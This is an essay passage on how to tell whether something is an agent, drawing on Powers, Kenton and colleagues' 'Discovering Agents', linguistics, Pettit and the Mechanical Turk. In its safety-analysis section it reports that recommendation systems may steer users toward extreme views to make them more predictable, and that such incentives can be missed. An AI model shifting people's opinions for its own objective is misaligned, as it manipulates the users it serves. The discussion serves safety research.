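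The correlation between the steering and the error is low, even though the crosswind equations make them exactly proportional, because real steering is less exact. When the driver keeps the error down to a few centimetres, bumps in the road and small slips of the hand can easily hide its relationship with the steering. The wind's push is much larger, so its relationship with the steering remains clear. A spectator with a wind gauge would see the steering wheel follow the wind almost perfectly and might conclude that the wind was controlling the driver.

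Even this near-perfect match would reveal little about her. Her steering shifts the car by 1.96 metres with a gain of 50 and would shift it by 1.98 metres with a gain of 100, so drivers who react very differently would look much the same. If a mechanic changed the steering so that each turn of the wheel had half the effect, any competent driver would turn it twice as far. How far she turns the wheel in a given wind therefore depends mostly on the car.

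Powers called this mistake the "behavioral illusion". His example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head, so it has to turn its head to follow a bug. The head turns exactly as far as the bug moves, but geometry makes this true of any bird that keeps the bug in view.

An experimenter who knows the three disturbances can tell which cursor a person has chosen by finding the one whose disturbance the handle cancels. A spectator who sees only the screen might guess that it is the cursor that stays still, but Powers points out that this would be much harder if the screen were full of other cursors that hardly moved.

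### A mouse on ice

Powers's test identifies things that hold a quantity steady, including thermostats. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a harder test, based on intervention. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. No other rock would stop the water better, but this one is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They argue that the agents-and-devices calculation could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They also point out that the calculation provides little evidence when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, since a description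 of the choice is already about as short as it can be.

Their example of an agent is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square the rest. If the mouse chooses to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. The table shows how its best choice changes if an experimenter alters the ice or moves the cheese.

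| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if mouse goes right | Chance of cheese if mouse goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the changes should go right in the first and last cases and left in the other two. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would do equally well in the first case, so an observer who saw only that case could not tell the two mice apart.

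Kenton and colleagues represent this in a *mechanised causal graph*, a diagram with two layers. The lower layer contains the events of a single trial: the mouse's choice (D), its position (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). Arrows run from D to X and from X to U, because the choice affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. The upper layer contains the rule that governs each event, called its *mechanism*. The mechanism for X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy.

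An experimenter can intervene on either layer. If she moves the mouse to the left-hand square after it has chosen, she changes an event, and it is too late for the mouse to choose differently. If she makes the ice more slippery for all future trials, she changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change and adapt. She has to wait until it has finished learning to measure its new policy.

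The graph for the mouse has arrows from the ice and the cheese's location to the policy. These arrows run against the order of events, because the mouse chooses before it slips or eats. The policy responds to what the mouse's choices will lead to, and Kenton and colleagues take this to be the mark of an agent.

### How the algorithm finds decisions and goals

In principle, the experimenter can draw the graph by holding all but two variables fixed, changing one of the two and checking whether the other responds. If it does, she draws an arrow from the variable she changed to the one that responded. She repeats this in both directions for every pair of variables, including the mechanisms.

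She then has to work out which responses reveal a goal. The mouse responds to changes in the ice, but that doesn't mean it cares about where it slides. Kenton and colleagues separate goals from means by cutting connections:

- To find out whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenter makes the cheese arrive regardless of where the mouse is. The mouse now has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.
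- To find out whether the mouse was adapting because of what its choices lead to, she makes its position independent of its choice, so that it lands in a random square whatever it does. It now has no reason to adapt when she moves the cheese.

An arrow between mechanisms is *terminal* if the response persists when the experimenter cuts off all effects of the supposed goal, but disappears when she cuts off all effects of the supposed choice. For the mouse, only the arrow from the cheese's location to the policy is terminal. A second algorithm labels the variable at the start of a terminal arrow as a *utility*, something an agent values for its own sake, and the variable at the end as a *decision*. So getting the cheese is the utility, the choice of direction is the decision, and the position is neither. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

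Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies the agents correctly if five assumptions hold. For instance, every agent must choose the best available policy after each change, and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. Real mice and drivers do not always choose the best policy, so the proof applies to an idealised case.

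With the interventions, we still need to assume that agents choose what is best for them, an assumption that is *normative* in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If the airport moved, a driver who wanted to go there and a driver who dreaded going there and always chose the worst option would change their routes in the same way. Interventions can therefore help to locate whatever is choosing the route, but they don't establish what it wants.

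### Reversing the steering

The same test can separate a driver from her car. Suppose a mechanic secretly fits extra gears between the steering linkage and the front wheels, so that turning the steering wheel left sends the car right. The driver then drives the car on an empty airfield in a crosswind.

At first, her steering makes things worse. When the wind pushes the car to the right, she turns the wheel to the left, which sends the car further to the right, so she turns the wheel further still. Engineers call this *positive feedback*, and Powers describes it in a driver who steers in the direction of the drift. With the sign of *G* reversed, the crosswind equations give a position about 4 centimetres to the left of the middle, when the car is actually leaving the runway. Powers warns that the algebra gives false answers when the feedback is positive and the gain is 1 or more.

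With practice, the driver learns to turn the steering wheel right to go left. Her policy has changed, because the same view through the windscreen now leads her to turn the wheel the other way. The linkage still responds to the steering wheel as it always did. The extra gears changed the effects of both the driver's movements and the linkage's, but only the driver adapted. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, she is an agent and the linkage is not.

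The experimenter has to hold the other variables fixed, because otherwise the linkage can seem to adapt too. Once the driver has relearned, a gust from the left makes the linkage move the opposite way from before. But if the experimenter turns the steering wheel herself by the same amount before and after the mechanic's change, the linkage moves the same way both times.

She can also check why the driver adapted. The driver changed her policy because of how her steering affected the car's path. If the mechanic disconnected the front wheels completely and told the driver, the driver would have no reason to relearn anything, because her steering would no longer affect where the car went.

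A lane-keeping computer might pass Powers's test and fail this one. It could control the car's position well enough to stay within a few centimetres of the middle of the lane in any ordinary wind. But if it always responded to a drift in the same way, it could not adapt to a change in the effect of its steering, so after the mechanic's visit it would steer off the road however often someone put the car back. A computer that learned from the results of its own steering could pass both tests.

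### Thermostats and trained policies

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the thermostat. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

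Kenton and colleagues apply this reasoning to *reinforcement learning*, which trains AI systems by trial and error, strengthening behaviour that earns a reward. Training produces a policy, which developers often then freeze so that it no longer learns. Suppose developers train a policy to drive in a simulator, freeze it and then reverse the steering. The policy will probably drive off the road. If they had reversed the steering before training, the process would have produced a policy that steered the other way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the trained policy, in general, is not.

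The words "in general" matter because a frozen policy may still respond to what has happened so far in a journey. If it detects that the car keeps turning the wrong way and starts to steer in the opposite direction, it has adapted without further training. The reason for excluding trained policies, that a frozen policy cannot adapt, would not apply to such a system. One would have to test each system and give it a chance to detect the change.

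Kenton and colleagues regard the need to consider where a system came from as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The thermostat's designers wanted a warm room, and the thermostat behaves as if it had that goal. This also helps to explain why Dennett treats the thermostat as a borderline case.

### When a safety analysis puts the agent in the wrong place

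Kenton and colleagues developed their method partly to improve safety analysis of AI systems. Researchers draw diagrams of a system's decisions and goals, and use them to work out what the system has an incentive to influence. They often just assume they know which parts of the system are agents. If they are wrong, they can miss a dangerous incentive.

For example, a common design for reinforcement learning has two parts, an *actor* and a *critic*. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each possible action will bring, and the actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward.

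Kenton and colleagues say that treating the critic as the only agent leads to a plainly wrong conclusion. An analyst might reasonably draw the diagram this way, because the actor only follows advice and so looks like machinery. But neither the state of the world nor the reward then lies on a path from the critic's decision to its goal, so the standard method implies that the system is not trying to influence them. If the system were driving a car, this would mean that it was not trying to influence where the car went. They credit the AI researcher Paul Christiano with raising the problem in 2019.

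Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds two agents, the actor and the critic. If an experimenter changes how actions affect the world and holds everything else fixed, the critic changes its predictions but the actor doesn't change its policy. The actor does adapt when the critic's predictions change. The standard method for finding incentives was designed for one agent, so it doesn't work on the correct diagram, which has two. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers would need a new method that captures the combined influence of the two parts. They also give a simpler diagram that treats the whole system as one agent, and the standard method finds the incentive to influence the world in that diagram.

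One reader disputed this analysis in a reply to *Discovering Agents*, an online post in which Kenton and his colleagues summarised their work. The reader said that a textbook version of the design is better understood as a single agent, with the critic as part of the mechanism behind the actor's decisions. Both sides agree that it is a mistake to treat the actor as mere machinery, but they disagree about how many agents there are.

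An analysis can also go wrong when it identifies the right agent but misses something the agent adapts to. Content recommendation systems may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. As a safeguard, Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and several other researchers had earlier proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for the user's actual clicks. Their diagram suggested that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

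Kenton and colleagues point out that the answer depends on where the model comes from. If its developers trained it on past clicks, the model already reflects how content changes people's opinions. If people had responded differently, the model would have predicted different clicks, and the system would have learned to recommend different things. So the system adapts to how its recommendations affect people, which counts as goal-directed influence under their definition. The original diagram looks the same in either case because it doesn't show the links between mechanisms.

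### Cases the algorithm gets wrong

Kenton and colleagues also give two cases where the algorithm fails. In the first, a person and a robot make separate decisions but share exactly the same goal. The algorithm links decisions through the goals they serve, so it treats the person and the robot as a single agent. It would presumably do the same with a driver and a navigator who both wanted only to reach the airport. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this by considering what each agent knows when it decides.

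In the second case, there are two agents. The first agent's choice directly affects only how well the second does, while the second agent's choice affects how well both do. The first agent can still benefit from its own policy, since the second may respond to it by acting differently. But the algorithm looks only for direct paths from a choice to a goal, so it finds the second agent and misses the first. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to influence others indirectly.

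### Objections and replies

A more basic difficulty came up in the discussion of the post. Anyone applying the definition to a physical system must first decide what counts as an event and what counts as a policy. One reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. The reader doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to help identify them.

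One of the researchers agreed that the method relies on this division, but replied that it arises naturally when a situation repeats. Suppose a driver makes the same trip every day. What she sees and how she turns the wheel are events, which vary within each trip. Her way of responding is her policy, which changes only between trips, as she learns from earlier ones. This works for creatures that learn slowly. But another reader objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event. For example, a driver might work out halfway round the first bend that the steering is reversed, and respond differently from then on. The reader added that other people may take this ability into account when deciding what to do.

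The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If she records only the wind, the linkage and the car's path, and not the driver's hands, the linkage will seem to adapt to the reversed steering, and the algorithm will label its movement a decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that labels such as "decision" and "utility" are relative to a choice of variables. The abstract of the later journal version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), says that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification that the 2022 abstract lacked. In the *Discovering Agents* discussion, one of the researchers expected that a less detailed set of variables would still show whether any agent was present, though perhaps not how many there were or which variables were decisions. The researcher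 had no results to support this.

The simple version of the procedure may have to test each ordered pair of variables under every combination of values of the other variables. With 6 two-valued variables, there are 30 ordered pairs and 16 combinations for each, or up to 480 comparisons. With 20 such variables, there could be nearly 100 million. When another reader asked how much computation the method needs, the researcher, who hadn't looked into it closely, thought it would grow with the square of the number of variables, but that accounts only for the number of pairs. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods, though these usually require further assumptions.

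The researcher also said that being able to run the experiment in principle matters more than whether it is practical, because that possibility makes claims about agents more precise even if nobody runs it. A reader objected that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments, empirical data and real systems, and the researcher conceded that this reply had been worded too strongly. The experiment is more practical for a car, because a mechanic can reverse the steering. It is much harder to change how a person responds to everything they read online.

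The remaining objection is that almost anything might count as an agent if we include whatever created it. When asked about spinal reflexes, the researcher replied that they would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. On this view, both a reflex and the ant's behaviour reflect decisions by evolution and inherit agency from it, as a thermostat does from its designers. This is consistent with the definition, but it makes evolution an agent, which many people would see as a reason to reject the definition.

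The researcher suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which do not merely inherit their agency from the process that made them. People would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not.

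## Is the agent the driver, the car, or the two together?

When a mechanic reversed the steering, only the driver adapted, so she is the agent by the causal test. Yet people say "the car braked" without feeling they have made a mistake. They may be using "the car" to mean the driver or the car itself. Only the second reading could suggest that they treat the car as an agent, and whether it does depends on what they think braking involves.

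### What people mean by "the car braked"

On the first reading, the name of one thing stands in for something connected with it, which linguists call *metonymy*. A waiter who says that table four wants the bill means the people sitting there. Some sentences about vehicles make sense only in this way. *The Bounds of Subjecthood*, Grimm's study of which nouns can be the subjects of which verbs, quotes the words "The tank accidentally backed into a tree" from a news report. A tank can't intend anything, so "accidentally" must mean that the crew didn't intend the collision.

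On the second reading, the car is the *grammatical agent*, the thing that does what the verb describes. Linguists have long disagreed about what this role involves. *Some thoughts on agentivity* (Cruse, 1973) opens with examples of the disagreement, such as whether the prisoners are agents in "John marched the prisoners", since they do the walking but John makes them do it.

*Agentivity Decomposition*, which restates Cruse's analysis in a form that a computer can check, lists four features that he distinguished:

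- an act of will, as in "John deliberately drifted downstream"
- force that comes from position, movement or energy, as in "The bullet smashed the collar-bone"
- getting someone else to act by giving an order, as in "The warder marched the prisoners"
- using the energy of one's own body, as in "John ran"

A subject passes Cruse's test if we can say "What it did was ...", and it needs at least one of these features to pass. When someone drives a car, the driver supplies the will, and the car supplies most of the energy and the force that flattens a fence. Frankfurt's coasting driver resembles John drifting downstream, since both exercise their will without supplying the power. "What the car did was brake" passes because the car exerts force, so passing doesn't imply that the car had a goal.

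### Cranes and forks

A person can load a truck with a crane or with a pitchfork. English speakers accept "The crane loaded the truck" but reject "The pitchfork loaded the truck" and "The fork ate spaghetti". Alexiadou and Schäfer study this difference in English, German, Dutch and Greek in *Instrument Subjects Are Agents or Causers*.

Alexiadou and Schäfer's first explanation is that a tool sounds natural as a subject if we can think of it as acting on its own once somebody has introduced it. We can say that camomile cured a patient, but not that a scalpel did, because the doctor has to guide the scalpel throughout. "The axe broke the window" sounds odd, but "The axe fell off the shelf and broke the window" is fine. "A ball broke the window" is fine without any added context, since we don't expect anyone to be holding the ball. They classify these subjects with storms and other natural forces,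 as *causers* that take part in an event without permanent human control.

This works for a thrown ball but not for a car that someone is driving. The driver controls the car throughout, as the surgeon controls the scalpel, so "The car flattened the fence" ought to sound as odd as "The scalpel cured the patient". Two of their own examples raise the same difficulty. They accept a crane that picks up a crate and a light aircraft that sprays fields, but both normally have somebody at the controls. They suggest that machines can act on their own, which is true of the motor in these cases but not of the steering.

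Grimm's account deals with this better. He gives each noun a set of features, such as whether the thing can move and whether it is *potent*, meaning that it has its own internal power or people think it does. Each verb requires certain features of its subject. "Hit" requires little more than movement, so a stick can hit a horse. Moving dirt from one place to another requires a potent subject, one that can bring the event about. A crane qualifies, but a shovel doesn't. A bullet in flight is potent because of its kinetic energy. It can kill a president, but it can't murder one, because murder requires an act of will.

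On Grimm's account, a car with its engine running is potent no matter who is steering. So people who accept "The car flattened the fence" seem to be responding to where the car's power comes from, and may have no view about who or what is guiding it.

Alexiadou and Schäfer have a second explanation for tools that do not seem to act on their own. "This key opened that door" sounds natural because it matters which key it was. They regard such a key as a grammatical agent. Greek provides some support, since a Greek speaker can use the passive to say that a door was opened "by this key", as with a person, but not "by the storm". Machines may qualify too, because people design them for particular jobs. A pocket calculator, unlike a pencil, can extract a square root. But if a key can be a grammatical agent, being one has little to do with having goals.

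Whether an object can count as the agent also depends on how we describe the result. A baton can jerk above a conductor's head but can't conduct Tchaikovsky's Fifth Symphony, and a chisel can cut sandalwood but can't cut it into a statuette. There is probably a similar difference between "The car turned into our street", which describes the car's movement, and "The car collected the children from school", where "the car" sounds more like a reference to a parent.

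Alexiadou and Schäfer acknowledge that most of these judgements are matters of degree. They relied on very few people: two for English, three for Dutch, and themselves for Greek and German. In *Re-Examining Instrumental Subjects from an Empirical Stance*, Grimm and de Marneffe checked Grimm's account against naturally produced sentences and found that it generally held up.

### Vehicles among the animate things

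Linguists who sort nouns into animate and inanimate have trouble with vehicles. *Animacy Encoding in English* (Zaenen, Carletta and colleagues, 2004) gives them their own class in a scheme for labelling the things people mention in conversation. Switchboard in NXT's *Animacy Status Tags*, which defines the labels for a collection of recorded American conversations, also has separate classes for organisations and for intelligent machines, such as computers and robots. Reducing the scheme to two classes, with places, times, ordinary objects and abstract things as inanimate, puts vehicles on the animate side with people and animals. The researchers chose the label, which helps them study how people talk about vehicles but doesn't in itself show that people think of vehicles as animate.

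Japanese speakers have to make a similar choice whenever they say that something is somewhere. Textbooks generally teach that *iru* is for animate beings and *aru* is for inanimate things, but Mori (2024), in *On the differences in the use of Japanese verbs of existence / location*, points out that usage does not always follow this rule. *The Grammar of 'Taxi ga iru'* (2006) takes its title from one of the puzzling cases, a sentence that uses *iru* to say that there is a taxi.

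According to Tofugu, a website for learners of Japanese, speakers use *aru* for buses parked in a depot with their engines off and no drivers, but can use *iru* for a bus waiting at a stop with its driver inside. Tofugu explains the difference by whether the speaker expects the bus to start moving, though it might look like metonymy, with the bus standing for the driver. The same rule applies to lifts and robots, which may have no driver. On this explanation, the driver matters because her presence is a sign that the bus will soon move. The choice of verb then depends more on movement than on goals, although a guide for learners may simplify what speakers do.

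### Crossing a line without acting

The requirements for the grammatical role also seem to be weaker for objects than for people. Joo, Yousif and colleagues (2022), in *No privileged link between intentionality and causation*, gave 400 people short stories about a man called Tom. In one, Tom is on a station platform with a yellow line that passengers are not supposed to cross. He either steps over it deliberately or blacks out in the heat and falls across it, and in both cases this delays the trains. People then rated, from 1 to 7, how natural or valid a sentence was as a description of the event.

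Sentences like "Tom crossed the line" received an average rating of 5.64 when Tom acted deliberately and 3.55 when he was unconscious. Ratings for sentences like "Tom caused the train delay" fell similarly, from 6.34 to 4.00. In a second experiment, with 600 people, some stories replaced Tom with an object or substance, such as storm water that floods the platform and crosses the line. Across both kinds of sentence, the average was 5.76 for Tom acting deliberately, 3.98 for Tom unconscious and 5.51 for the inanimate things. People accepted that the water crossed the line, although it had no more choice than the unconscious Tom.

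Joo and colleagues compare this to the word "big". We call a pen big even though it is smaller than a small planet, because we judge each against others of its kind. Similarly, we expect a person who does something to intend it, know about it and control it, but we expect water only to have an effect. The high rating for water therefore doesn't mean that people credited it with agency.

The same method could separate the two readings of a sentence about a car. Suppose a driver faints and her car rolls over the white line at a junction. "She crossed the line" should sound odd, as the similar sentence about Tom did. "The car crossed the line" should also sound odd if "the car" stands for the driver, but it should sound normal if the car itself is the grammatical agent. Joo and colleagues note that their stories all ended badly and they don't know whether the effect would be the same if Tom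 had been pushed. That could matter for cars, because being pushed is closer to being steered.

### The case for the driver alone

People can describe the same event with either the driver or the car as the subject of the sentence, so grammar doesn't show which of them is guiding the behaviour towards a goal. One answer is that only the driver is an agent, because the car has no goals of its own.

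The best argument for attributing the goal to the driver is what happens when she and the car separate. If the car breaks down on the motorway, she rings for a taxi and carries on to the airport, while the car stays on the hard shoulder. If she lends the car to her brother, he drives it to the stadium. The goal goes with the person, so it makes sense to say it was the driver's all along.

The main objection is that this argument would also exclude her arms. They have no more interest in the airport than the car has, and if she broke one she would find another way to get there. We must then either explain why the agent includes the arms that carry out her decisions but not the steering wheel, or accept that the agent is only some part of her brain.

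A defender can reply that the driver's arms are parts of one living body, which feeds and repairs them, and that she can't lend them to her brother. This seems a good reason to treat her skin as the agent's boundary for most purposes. But explaining what holds a body together doesn't address the original claim, which was about what guides the car.

### The case for the pair

Another answer is that the driver and the car make up one agent. We want to explain how a tonne of metal gets round a closed street and reaches the airport. Neither the driver nor the car would do this alone, because the driver can't run at 100 kilometres an hour and the car can't find its way. Course corrections also depend on both, since even an attentive driver can't make them if the steering linkage is disconnected.

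*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) discusses the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we can treat the stick as part of what they act and observe with. Some people experience objects this way. For *Shift and Blend* (2020), Rozendaal, van Beek and colleagues interviewed six visually impaired people and a trainer about guide dogs, and 16 students who had tried a motorised backpack that shifts on the wearer's back, away from obstacles and towards light. One guide-dog user described his dog as an extra sensory organ, and students described the backpack as "sort of like your eyes". But these reports concern how it feels to use something, and a person can feel at one with a stick without the two forming a new agent.

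The main objection to counting the pair as an agent is that such agents would be everywhere. A new one would exist whenever the driver held an umbrella, yet it would never have a goal that she lacked. The car explains how she can get to the airport so quickly, but what she wants is enough to explain why the pair is going there.

The objection is weaker if the object has aims too. Rozendaal and colleagues classify objects by whether people experience them as serving the user's intentions and as having intentions of their own. An object that does neither is a thing, one that only serves the user is a tool, one that only seems to have its own intentions is an agent, and one that does both is a partner. An ordinary car would be a tool, and a guide dog can be a partner. Rozendaal and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car might also seem to have motives, for example when it leaves the motorway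 to avoid a traffic jam.

A pair can even behave as if it had a goal that neither member has. Suppose, using invented figures, that the driver aims for the middle of the lane with a gain of 50. A badly adjusted lane-keeping computer aims for a line 0.3 metres to the right with a gain of 25. If *p* is the car's distance to the right of the middle, the two corrections add up to

50 × (0 - p) + 25 × (0.3 - p) = 75 × (0.1 - p)

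The right-hand side describes a single controller with a gain of 75 that aims for a line 10 centimetres to the right. Nothing is actually aiming for that line, but if an observer pushed the car sideways, it would keep returning almost exactly there, and Powers's test would suggest that something was aiming for it. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car moves to about 29 centimetres from the middle, and if someone switches off the computer, it moves to the middle.

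This is a better case for a combined agent than the ordinary car, because the driver's aim alone doesn't explain where the car settles, but it still isn't a very strong one. A ball held between two springs also settles at a point where neither spring alone would leave it, and nobody thinks the springs have formed an agent. In practice, the compromise might not last either, because an attentive driver would notice that the car was off-centre and steer harder against the computer.

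### When the answer depends on the frame

Abel and colleagues would reject the choice between these answers. They argue that a system has agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that an observer must make before deciding whether something is an agent. They start from four conditions, based largely on an account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Abel and colleagues argue that the observer must choose a standard for each condition.

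The observer can draw the agent's boundary round the driver, round the car without her, or round both. Abel and colleagues point out that moving the boundary can change important facts about an agent, such as which policy is best for it. In the reversed-steering example, if the boundary encloses only the driver, her actions are movements of the steering wheel, and the reversal changes her best policy. If it encloses both driver and car, the actions are movements along the road. The best policy for going round a parked van is then the same as it was before the reversal, which is now a fault inside the agent.

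In an example from Abel and colleagues, a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, and the source of the action is the ball and its operator, not the wall. Following Kenton and colleagues, they add that the source depends on which variables the observer includes. If the car is a taxi, for example, and the observer includes the conversation inside it, the passenger may be the source of the choice of destination.

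An observer can find a goal to fit almost anything, as with Dennett's lectern. Abel and colleagues suggest that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a principle for deciding which ones are meaningful. One such principle, Dennett's, is that the goal should be useful for explaining the system. The goal of reaching the airport can be useful for explaining the car to someone who can't see the driver.

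If any change of output in response to an input counts as adapting, the car adapts whenever the driver turns the wheel. A stricter standard would exclude the car, because it only follows a fixed rule that connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. A strict enough standard would exclude the driver too, because one could describe her as following a fixed rule that determines what she does next from everything she has experienced.

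Two observers who both draw the boundary around the car's bodywork can still disagree about whether the car is an agent if they make different choices about the other three conditions. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and have not yet defined a frame mathematically or formally proved that agency depends on one.

### Whether this makes the answer arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how an observer should choose. But a property can depend on a frame without being a matter of taste. A cup in the car's cup holder is at rest relative to the car and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road. Both statements are true, and anyone who knows the car's speed can convert one into the other. Agency is only partly like motion, because Abel and colleagues have no rule for converting a claim about agency from one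 frame to another.

Some frames also lead to better predictions than others. An observer who attributes the goal of reaching the airport to the bodywork will be wrong as soon as the driver's brother borrows the car. An observer who attributes it to the pair will correctly predict that the two will arrive, but not which of them will go through to departures. An observer who attributes it to the driver will predict both correctly. But the pair is enough for a pedestrian who wants to cross the road and only needs to know whether the car will stop. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be a principle for choosing frames. If so, the answer depends on what the observer needs to predict, and once that is clear, the observer can't choose just any frame.

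A more serious objection comes from one version of the account that Abel and colleagues adapted, which requires a system to define its own individuality, as a living cell does by maintaining its membrane. The driver's body does something similar, but a factory set the car's boundary, and nothing maintains a boundary around the driver and car together. This would favour the driver as the agent, wherever the observer prefers to draw the line.

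Abel and colleagues could reply that somebody still has to decide that self-made boundaries are the ones that matter. That is true, but somebody also had to decide what "mammal" means, and whether a whale is one still doesn't depend on who is looking. Their argument shows that we need a standard before we can say whether something is an agent, but not that every standard is equally good.

### Groups that act through people

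Like a car, a company can do nothing unless people do things for it. If that ruled out agency, companies could not be agents either. In *How to tell if a group is an agent*, Pettit (2014) argues that some groups are agents in their own right and not just fronts for individuals.

According to Pettit, the evidence that can establish this in practice comes from dealing with the group, directly or indirectly, as one person deals with another. He holds that all the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments. To make them, a group must be able to act flexibly as its goals require, and its members must go along with some voice that speaks for it, such as an authorised spokesperson or an agreed procedure. Suppose a taxi firm promises a customer a car at six. If the driver falls ill, the firm sends another driver, and if the dispatcher who made the promise resigns, the firm still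 has to keep it.

Pettit also says that members who want their group to be as rational as an agent must give it an identity and integrity of its own. An invented example shows why following the majority is not enough. The firm's three owners agree that they should buy another car only if the airport is short of taxis and the firm can afford one, and then they vote.

| | Is the airport short of taxis? | Can the firm afford a car? | Should the firm buy one? |
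|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second owner | Yes | No | No |
| Third owner | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each owner is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for buying a car and a majority votes against buying it. To avoid this, the firm needs a procedure that sometimes overrides the majority. The owners might vote only on the two reasons and let the decision follow from them. The firm would then buy the car, although two of its three owners think it shouldn't. That makes its decision more than a summary of what its owners want, so there is some point in treating the firm as an agent.

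An ordinary car and its driver do not meet these conditions. Nobody can make a contract with the car, and a promise from the driver is hers alone. If another motorist flashes their headlights and the car flashes back and gives way, any agreement is with the driver, although it may look like one with the car. Her brother is not bound by it if he takes over at the next service station, whereas a new dispatcher inherits the firm's promises. Only the driver has opinions, so the pair has no conflicting views to reconcile.

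The driver with the badly adjusted lane-keeping computer comes a little closer, since the two have different aims and the car ends up on a line that neither chose. But they have no procedure for deciding together where the car should go. Nor could they answer as a pair if a passenger asked why the car was 10 centimetres off-centre, though the driver or a mechanic could.

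## Can behaviour show whether a machine is being operated by a hidden person?

Passengers can ask a driver why the car is off-centre because they know she is there, but audiences of the Turk, a chess-playing figure in Turkish dress, did not know that a person was operating it. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, built it in six months after telling the Empress Maria Theresa in 1769 that he could outdo a show of magnetic and mechanical experiments. The Turk beat Benjamin Franklin and Frederick the Great but lost to the French masters Philidor and Légal. After von Kempelen died in 1804, his son sold it to Johann Maelzel, who later exhibited it in the United States.

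The figure sat behind a chest with a chessboard on top. Before a game, Maelzel opened the chest's doors and held a candle behind the machinery to make it seem that nobody was inside, but an operator was hidden there. Evans (1939), in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*, reprints an 1857 account that he credits to the Turk's last owner, J. K. Mitchell. According to Mitchell, the operator had a sliding seat and moved between compartments during the inspection. With the doors shut, he followed the game on his own board. The opponent's chessmen contained magnets, which held up small iron discs beneath the squares of the upper board. When someone lifted a piece, its disc dropped and swung, and when they put the piece down, another disc rose. The operator copied the move, chose a reply and guided the Turk's left arm with a pantograph, a device of linked rods that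 reproduces a movement somewhere else. He also started some wheels that did nothing but make noise.

### Poe's seventeen observations

In "Maelzel's Chess-Player" (1836), Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Turk had a hidden operator. Pollin (1997) reprints the essay in *April 1836 (Texts)*. Mouret, a chess player who had worked for Maelzel, had already revealed the secret in 1834. But Poe listed 17 observations to support his argument, so we can check which of his inferences were sound.

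Poe began with an argument that needed no observations. In a calculation, each step follows from the data, so a machine such as Charles Babbage's calculating engine can carry it out. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the one before, and nobody knows what the opponent will do. Poe concluded that only a mind could play. He was wrong, because a machine can play by following a rule that gives a reply to any position, without predicting how the game will go. In 1912, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that did this for one simple ending, and chess programs now do it for every position.

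Poe also argued that a true machine would always win, whereas the Turk sometimes lost. He thought that if someone could make a machine play chess at all, making it beat everyone would be no harder in principle. But early chess programs lost many games to people, and when two programs play each other, they can't both win. A defeat is therefore no evidence of a person inside. Today, people are more likely to suspect a hidden computer when a player hardly ever makes a mistake.

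Poe also used the Turk's timing as a clue. It did not move at regular intervals, although Maelzel could easily have arranged this by limiting the opponent's time. Poe inferred that regularity didn't matter to whatever was playing, so it was not a pure machine. This argument is also weak, since a program may search for longer in a difficult position. His argument about the Turk's head and eyes is better. They moved only when the next move was obvious. An inventor who wanted to imitate thought would have made them move in difficult positions, but a man inside would be too busy thinking then to work them. This is decent evidence that a single controller with limited attention was both choosing the moves and working the head and eyes, though that controller need not be human.

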